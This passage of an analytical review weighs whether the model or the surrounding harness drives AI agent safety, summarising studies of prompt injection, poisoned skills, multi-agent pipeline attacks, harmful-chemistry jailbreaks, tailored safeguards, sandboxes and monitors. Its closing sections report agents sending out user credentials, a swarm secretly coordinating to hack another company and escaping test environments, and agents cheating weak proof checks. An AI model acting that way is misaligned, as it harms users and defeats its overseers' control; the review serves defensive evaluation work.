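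Their explanations are less certain. They credit Claude Code's pause before running a command for Opus's ten passes in the top row, but Sonnet had the same pause and passed only three times. They credit security guidance in Copilot CLI's prompt for the results against the web address. They changed the whole harness each time, so the experiment cannot confirm either explanation. Each cell in the table also comes from repeated runs of one example, so ten passes out of ten show that the agent handles that example consistently, but it might do worse on a similar attack with different wording.

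Changing the model or the harness made no difference to another attack. When a project called for an old version of a package with a published security flaw, all nine configurations installed it in all 30 runs. Bagmar and Saraf then wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks each installation command before it runs, partly by looking up known flaws. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried, including the outdated package. It missed a misleading error message, which no configuration had followed in the earlier runs. They tested the program only on the attacks they had designed it for, so its success on others is unknown.

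### Products compared as they are sold

Companies usually sell a model and a harness together, and a comparison of finished products cannot separate the two. *HarnessSafe* (2026) reports attack success rates of 1.27% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and 10.81% for Hermes with Kimi K3. The difference could come from either part or from the combination. (A second experiment in the same paper keeps Claude Code and changes only the model.)

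*SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading product comparisons can be. The researchers tested eight agent products on poisoned "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts that a user installs. Some attacks did harm during the first task that used the skill. Others altered the skill during one task so that it did harm in a later one. The researchers then moved the models from the safest and least safe products into OpenCode, a harness that can run both.

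| Configuration | Immediate harm | Delayed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 27.4% | 9.4% |
| Opus 4.7 in OpenCode | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 86.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 76.1% | 50.0% |

The two products differed by 59 points on immediate harm and 60 on delayed harm. When their models ran in the same harness, the gaps were 41 and 10.5 points. Treating the products' delayed-harm results as a comparison of models would therefore overstate the difference almost sixfold. Ning and colleagues conclude that both the model and the harness contribute and that a secure agent needs protection in each.

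Their figures suggest that attacks on Opus succeeded less often in Claude Code because the agent used the poisoned file less often, which is less reassuring than their description of Claude Code as a secure harness for Opus. A language model read each run and recorded whether the agent had used the file. In the runs where it had, immediate attacks succeeded against Opus 41.3% of the time in Claude Code and 40.5% in OpenCode. If an attack can succeed only when the agent uses the file, Opus must have used it in about 66% of runs in Claude Code and 87% in OpenCode. For delayed harm, the corresponding rates of use are 23% and 74%.

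Much of the protection therefore came from Opus not using the poisoned files in Claude Code. That protection is real if the harness steers agents away from files they do not need. If Opus overlooked the files, a later version that used skills better could lose it. Once Opus had used the file, it was also more resistant to delayed attacks in Claude Code (41.5% against 53.2%), so the harness may have helped in another way.

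*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2026) ran 65 attacks on each of two frameworks for building agents and reported refusal rates of 52.3% for AutoGen and 30.8% for CrewAI. The difference is too large to be chance, but the study counted an agent as having refused if it made no progress toward the attacker's goal. Without results on harmless versions of the same tasks, AutoGen's higher rate could reflect either caution or incompetence.

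### Ten agents in one pipeline

Most of these experiments used one agent at a time. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a ten-agent pipeline, which is closer to the invoice firm's system. Its agents include an orchestrator, a planner, researchers, a coder and several kinds of reviewer. They tested it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 against four attacks, including false content in a retrieved page and an impostor in place of an agent.

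Every combination of model and attack had an average success rate between 61% and 86%. The reviewers seldom helped, and the pipeline recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the architecture, because success rates varied by 25 points between attacks but only 7 points between models.

The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it used the same pipeline throughout. Results differed between attacks partly because some attacks work better than others and partly because the paper defined success differently for different attacks. An attack through a retrieved page succeeded if the false content passed through at least two hand-offs unnoticed, while an attack on the plan succeeded if the agents followed less than half of it. The 7-point figure is also doubtful, since the paper elsewhere gives rates of 61% to 72% for that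 attack, a spread of 11 points.

The paper also offers a formal argument. It defines an attack's success as the probability that a message $m$ between two agents breaks a rule $\mathcal{B}_k$ that the pipeline should have enforced:

$$\mathcal{S} = \Pr\left[\mathcal{B}_k(m,(a_i,a_j)) = 0\right].$$

The probability of a message that breaks a rule depends on the model, because the agents' models write most of the messages. Bappy and colleagues' own results show this, since Sonnet 4.5 was more robust than the other two models on every attack. They nevertheless infer that changing the model cannot change $\mathcal{S}$, because the model does not appear on the right-hand side of its formula.

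The study establishes that three models from different companies all failed often in a pipeline without checks between agents. To show that the architecture was responsible, the researchers would have had to add such checks and repeat the attacks. The multi-CaMeL experiment did something similar, and attacks that had crossed between agents stopped working.

### Why the conclusions differ

The table puts the six comparisons side by side. The ranges are differences in percentage points between the best and worst option.

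| Comparison | One model, different harnesses | One harness, different models | What the researchers credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 6 to 49 | 66 to 78 | Safety training, and the harness for stronger models |
| Yang and colleagues | Under 3 to 9 | 22 to 31 | The model |
| Bai and colleagues | 16 to 42 | 43 to 51 | The configuration |
| Bagmar and Saraf | 0 to 100, by attack | 0 to 100, by attack | The pair |
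| Ning and colleagues | 8 to 30 | 19 to 41 | Both |
| Bappy and colleagues | Not tested | 2 to 11 | The pipeline |

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. The model will appear to matter a great deal in a study that includes both weak and strong models, but hardly at all in one that compares three models with similar weaknesses. Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the harness matters more for stronger models has a related problem, because Qwen3.5-4B caused harm on at least 89% of tasks with every harness, so its harm rate had little room to vary.

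Separating the model's effect from the harness's also requires enough models to run in more than one harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyzed 166 results on how well coding agents complete their work. Across the full set, the model appeared to account for 53% of the variation in ability and the harness for 38%, but most of the models had run in only one harness, so the data could not clearly separate the two. Among models and harnesses that each appeared in at least two combinations, the model accounted for 81%, the harness for 14% and their interaction for 5%. These figures concern competence, and the shares for safety could differ.

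How much the harness matters also depends on the kind of failure being tested. To resist the malicious projects in the Trojan Horse tests, a model has to notice something wrong in code that looks ordinary, and a harness without a scanner may do little to help. In HarnessRisk, the model has to decide whether an instruction has the user's authority, and the way the harness presents the instruction's source influences that decision. This would explain why GLM-5.2's results varied so little across harnesses in the Trojan Horse tests and so much in HarnessRisk, though the two studies also used mostly different harnesses. Other studies tested different failures. Zhang and colleagues measured overreach, and Gringras counted unsafe answers.

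For the invoice firm, the most important limitation is that these experiments mainly varied the harness's prompts, tools, action loops and ways of presenting information. Feng and colleagues switched off the built-in protections, and *HarnessSafe* used the most permissive setting that each product offered. Evidence that the model matters more than the harness under these conditions is little help in judging a bank tool that refuses unapproved payments.

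The few results on enforced checks look different. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 18 models on attacks delivered through the descriptions of an agent's tools. A typical model's attack success rate varied by 10.2 points across nine frameworks, which is close to the figure in V3AST-Bench. One framework was clearly safer with all 18 models. It refused to register two tools with the same name, which blocked some of the attacks even though nobody had designed the rule to inspect tool descriptions.

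*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) used an automated search to design safeguards for each model and type of work, combining fixed software rules with checks by a language model. On one group of tests, the safeguards cut the success rate of harmful user requests from 50.9% to 12.6%, and that of attacks through outside material from 40.4% to 7.4%. The agents completed 3.3 percentage points less of their harmless work. The 38-point drop for harmful requests is more than four times the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst harness for a typical model in V3AST-Bench. The two numbers come from different tests, so they are not strictly comparable, and the safeguards relied partly on a model's judgment. But the results suggest that a firm could gain much more by adding suitable checks to its pipeline than by moving the same model from one unprotected harness to another.

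## Whether better aligned models make pipeline design matter less

The invoice firm will probably replace its model every year or so, and most new models resist attacks better than the ones they replace. If next year's model almost never makes a bad payment, a firm that rebuilds its pipeline now may be paying for protection it won't need for long.

Economists would ask whether the model and the pipeline are substitutes or complements. Let $r(m,p)$ be the share of cases in which model $m$ does harm in pipeline $p$. The benefit of a protected pipeline over a plain one is

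$$B(m) = r(m,\text{plain}) - r(m,\text{protected}).$$

If better models and good pipeline design are substitutes, $B(m)$ shrinks as models improve, and design matters less. If they are complements, $B(m)$ grows, because a better model benefits more from a good design. A bank tool that blocks unapproved payments looks like a substitute for a careful model, which would rarely request one. The record of past invoices that could expose the five shell companies is a complement, since only a capable model would notice the problems in the descriptions.

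Published results seem to support both predictions. Hagag and colleagues found that the behavior of strongly aligned models barely changed between arrangements of agents, while some weaker models did about four times as much harm in the worst arrangement as alone. Feng and colleagues concluded that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models.

### Floors and ceilings

A harm rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a model that almost never fails, or almost always does, has little room to move. Statisticians call these floor and ceiling effects. Odds make them easier to see. The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by the success rate, so a pipeline that multiplies the odds by $k$ changes a failure rate $p$ to $p'$, where

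$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a bad pipeline multiplies every model's odds of failure by four, and a good one divides them by four.

| Starting failure rate | In the bad pipeline | Change in points | In the good pipeline | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | +5.5 | 0.5% | −1.5 |
| 50% | 80.0% | +30.0 | 20.0% | −30.0 |
| 95% | 98.7% | +3.7 | 82.6% | −12.4 |

Each pipeline shifts the odds equally for all three models, but in percentage points the effect looks largest for the model that starts at 50%. Comparing that model with the 2% model would suggest that pipelines matter less for better models, while comparing it with the 95% model would suggest that they matter more. Hagag and colleagues' safest models were close to the floor, and Feng and colleagues' weakest model was close to the ceiling.

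Some of the original contrasts reverse when measured in odds. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, the worst arrangement with an orchestrator multiplied the odds of harm by 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 (whose harm rate rose from 1% to 7%) and by 5.5 for GPT-4o (from 10% to 38%). In Feng and colleagues' tests, the odds in the worst harness were five times those in the best for the weak Qwen3.5-4B, and 1.5 times for Claude Opus 4.8. Odds ratios depend on a handful of cases when rates are near 0% or 100%, so these figures do not establish the reverse conclusion. However, they do mean that neither study settles how a pipeline's effect changes as models improve.

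The right scale for measuring a pipeline's effect depends on the decision. If the invoice firm makes 10,000 payments a year, the good pipeline cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.5% and prevents about 150 bad payments, three quarters of the total. For the model that fails 95% of the time, the same pipeline prevents only 13% of failures, though the drop in percentage points is eight times as large.

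### A safe model in an unsafe harness

A model's low rate of harmful responses when tested alone may also rise when the model runs in a pipeline. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 requests for harmful chemistry. Each model answered alone and in five harnesses for scientific research, which add instructions, tools and repeated calls without changing the model.

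In the direct test, the researchers made each request three times and counted the attack as successful if any answer gave harmful help. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker revised each request based on the model's replies. The table shows the attack success rates. Of the harnesses, DrugAgent had the largest effect on direct requests.

| Model | Direct, alone | Direct, in DrugAgent | Adaptive, alone | Adaptive, in the five harnesses |
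|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 72% | 56% | 36% to 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 50% | 2% | 38% to 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 28% | 10% | 28% to 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 4% | 2% | 8% to 30% |

The results for direct requests fit the prediction that better alignment makes pipeline design matter less, since DrugAgent's effect falls from 70 points for the oldest model to zero for the newest. The results for the adaptive attack do not fit it. GPT-5.5 was 54 points safer than GPT-5.2 when each model ran alone, but only 8 points safer on average across the five harnesses, and it was 24 points less safe in the CACTUS harness.

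The 2% success rate against GPT-5.5 alone is probably too low, because simpler rewordings succeeded on up to 26% of requests to the same model. An attacker who picked the best of the tested methods would have succeeded 26% of the time against the model alone and 52% to 60% of the time in the harnesses. The harnesses still make the model much less safe, though by less than the adaptive results suggest. The researchers also ran the adaptive attack only once on each configuration because of its cost.

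The zero for GPT-6 Luna may have little to do with alignment. The model explicitly refused 46.0% of direct requests when it worked alone and 8.7% in DrugAgent, so the harness made it refuse less often. Few of the additional answers counted as harmful, perhaps because they were incomplete or contained chemistry errors. If so, a more capable model could also refuse less often in the harness and do harm. Copies of GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, and Lee and colleagues want experts to check whether those judged harmful were correct.

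The experiments did not identify which part of a harness made the model less safe. Switching off the memory or external tools in one harness, or the tools in another, changed GPT-5.5's adaptive rate by at most 4 points. Making an agent more useful did not always make it less safe. With GPT-5.2, the harness STELLA raised the score on a set of hard science questions from 62% to 76%, while the success rate of direct requests stayed at 2%. A firm that wants to drop a safeguard because its new model scores well should first repeat the test in its own pipeline.

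### Lighter rules for a safer model

None of those harnesses was designed as a safeguard. *EvoSafeHarness* uses an automated search to design safeguards and tests how much they help models of different strength. The search produced a separate set of safeguards for each of five models in each of three kinds of work: managing files, finance and telecom customer service. The experiment compared these with three defenses, including CaMeL and Progent, that stayed the same for every model. The table gives averages over the three kinds of work, with harm measured on harmful user requests.

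| Model | Harm, no defense | Harm, Progent | Harm, tailored | Harmless tasks, no defense | Harmless tasks, Progent | Harmless tasks, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 84.5% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| GLM-5 | 45.7% | 16.2% | 10.5% | 82.0% | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 54.3% | 17.1% | 4.8% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 78.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 71.1% | 44.4% | 77.8% |
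| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 81.0% | 19.0% | 32.4% | 91.1% | 54.4% | 82.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 carried out 2 of 105 harmful requests (1.9%) with no defense and 1 with tailored safeguards, so the test had almost no room to show an improvement. All three fixed defenses left the undefended rate unchanged and reduced the harmless work the model completed by 13 to 28 percentage points. For a model this safe, a strict general-purpose defense against misuse reduced usefulness with almost no gain in safety. Safeguards had more room to help against planted instructions, which succeeded in 8 of 105 cases against the undefended Sonnet and in 1 with tailored safeguards.

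The search also produced different designs for different models. When planted text told an agent to copy a file to a hidden folder, Sonnet rarely complied. Its safeguards are a reminder that tool results are untrusted and a check by a separate instance of the model on whether copying the file is harmful and whether it serves the task. GLM-5 complied more often, so its safeguards also track where data goes and use fixed software rules to block dangerous commands, hidden locations and secret files.

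Only two of the 15 sets of safeguards screen incoming text for planted instructions, and both belong to Sonnet. The screener is another copy of the model it protects, so it can catch only attacks the model can recognize. This kind of safeguard therefore complements a good model. For weaker models, the search relied on safeguards that compare each action with the user's request. In one finance case, planted text turned an order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell them. The safeguards did not detect the planted text, but they blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

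Some protections did not depend on the model's strength. All five finance designs, including Sonnet's, keep a ledger of past transactions, because permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. The invoice firm's running total for split invoices is the same kind of rule, so a better model would probably not make it unnecessary.

The comparison somewhat favors tailoring because the search could use tasks from the same benchmark to tune its safeguards, while the fixed defenses were not adjusted. The final scores do, however, come from tasks the search had not used. Tailored safeguards were not always the safest. Progent held DeepSeek V4-Flash to 19.0% harm, compared with 32.4% for the tailored safeguards, but the system completed 28 points less harmless work. A stricter test of whether safeguards must fit the model would swap Sonnet's light rules with GLM-5's heavy ones, but the main results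 do not include that test.

### Safety gained by doing less

Progent's low harm rates came with a large loss of useful work, and a harness can produce the same trade-off unintentionally. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents on 157 sequences of requests. The user first asks for harmless edits to files and, in most sequences, later asks for a change that would leave a file in an unsafe state. The test scores only the file's final state, so an agent that objects but then makes the change fails.

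In a simple harness that could only list, read and write files, nine models made the unsafe change 44.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 92.9%. The researchers then tested some of the models in other harnesses. Haiku's rate in Claude Code was 24.4%, close to its rate in the simple harness, and Gemini remained highly vulnerable in Hermes and OpenClaw. GPT-5.3's rate in Codex was only 3.8%, but the agent also took fewer of the harmless actions.

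If a faulty harness dropped half of all requests at random, a 20% harm rate would become 10% and a 90% completion rate would become 45%, though the model's judgment would be no better. The lower harm rate might also be temporary, because a more capable model could get past whatever had stopped the earlier one from acting, and the harm would return along with the useful work. Approval checks in a bank tool do not have this weakness, because they block a bad payment however competently the agent requests it.

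### What developers do with their own agents

The companies with the strongest models also run large teams of agents, and they still enforce limits on those agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 of Anthropic's agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

The agents that worked on an earlier proof, published in September, needed direction from a researcher and a special platform that tracked which parts were ready to work on. The new team had one lead, 999 helpers, ordinary programming tools and a shared database. A better model seems to have replaced part of the pipeline, although the new team also started with 47 results that the earlier team had proved.

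The safety limits stayed in place. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Martin's reason for using several layers is that no single layer can contain a team of agents. The demonstration did not include an unprotected team for comparison, so it does not show how much harm the limits prevented.

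Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, distinguishes training and other safeguards that make a failure less likely from sandboxes, network restrictions and similar limits that cap the damage when one happens. On one benchmark, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when an attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

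In an internal exercise, a tester tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address. Training offered little protection because the instruction came from the person Claude was supposed to obey. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack. It recommends designing containment first and then shaping the model's behavior. It also warns that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than the untrusted text the report is based on.

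Enforced limits fail too. In another case, planted instructions led an agent to send a user's files out through Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox had to allow. Anthropic found that the failures were in the parts it had built itself, not in the established security software.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra puts more weight on training, but the company has also had a serious containment failure. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that outside investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files to examine, and that OpenAI had noticed agents breaking out of test environments two months earlier.

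Agents in Anthropic's own tests reached real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company treats the security failure and the model faults as separate problems with separate remedies.

Instructions in a prompt may not prevent cheating when the software's checks are weak. The technology site tbreak reports that cheating spread in a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematics problems. The prompt told the agents that their proofs must be genuine and that any attempt to get around the checks would be detected. The software checked the form of each proof and whether it compiled, but did not fully check that it proved the stated theorem.

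Better training of each agent may not prevent such failures. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that researchers know very little about how agents behave in groups, despite progress in alignment, and that harmless quirks in individual agents could add up to bad outcomes.

Some users of the newest models disagree with this emphasis on containment. Yegge, who runs 50 to 60 agents to build a video game, argues in *Fences, not Sandboxes* (2026) that controls such as sandboxes suit models with poor judgment, and expects the best models to be governed by laws instead. This view matches the substitutes prediction, and Yegge has used such models unusually heavily, but a ten-person game studio has less to lose than a bank. Yegge also divides roles by model, allowing only Claude Fable to talk to humans.

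Safeguards can determine who gets to use a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos.

The strongest argument against treating model and pipeline as substitutes is that people give better models more power. Anthropic reports that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Suppose a firm lets a model make payments. If $p$ is the chance that a payment is bad and $L$ is the most the firm can lose on it, the expected loss per payment is at most $p \times L$. With a 1% failure rate and a limit of €5,000, this maximum is €50. If a new model lowers the rate to 0.1%, the maximum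 falls to €5 under the same limit, but rises to €100 if the firm raises the limit to €100,000.
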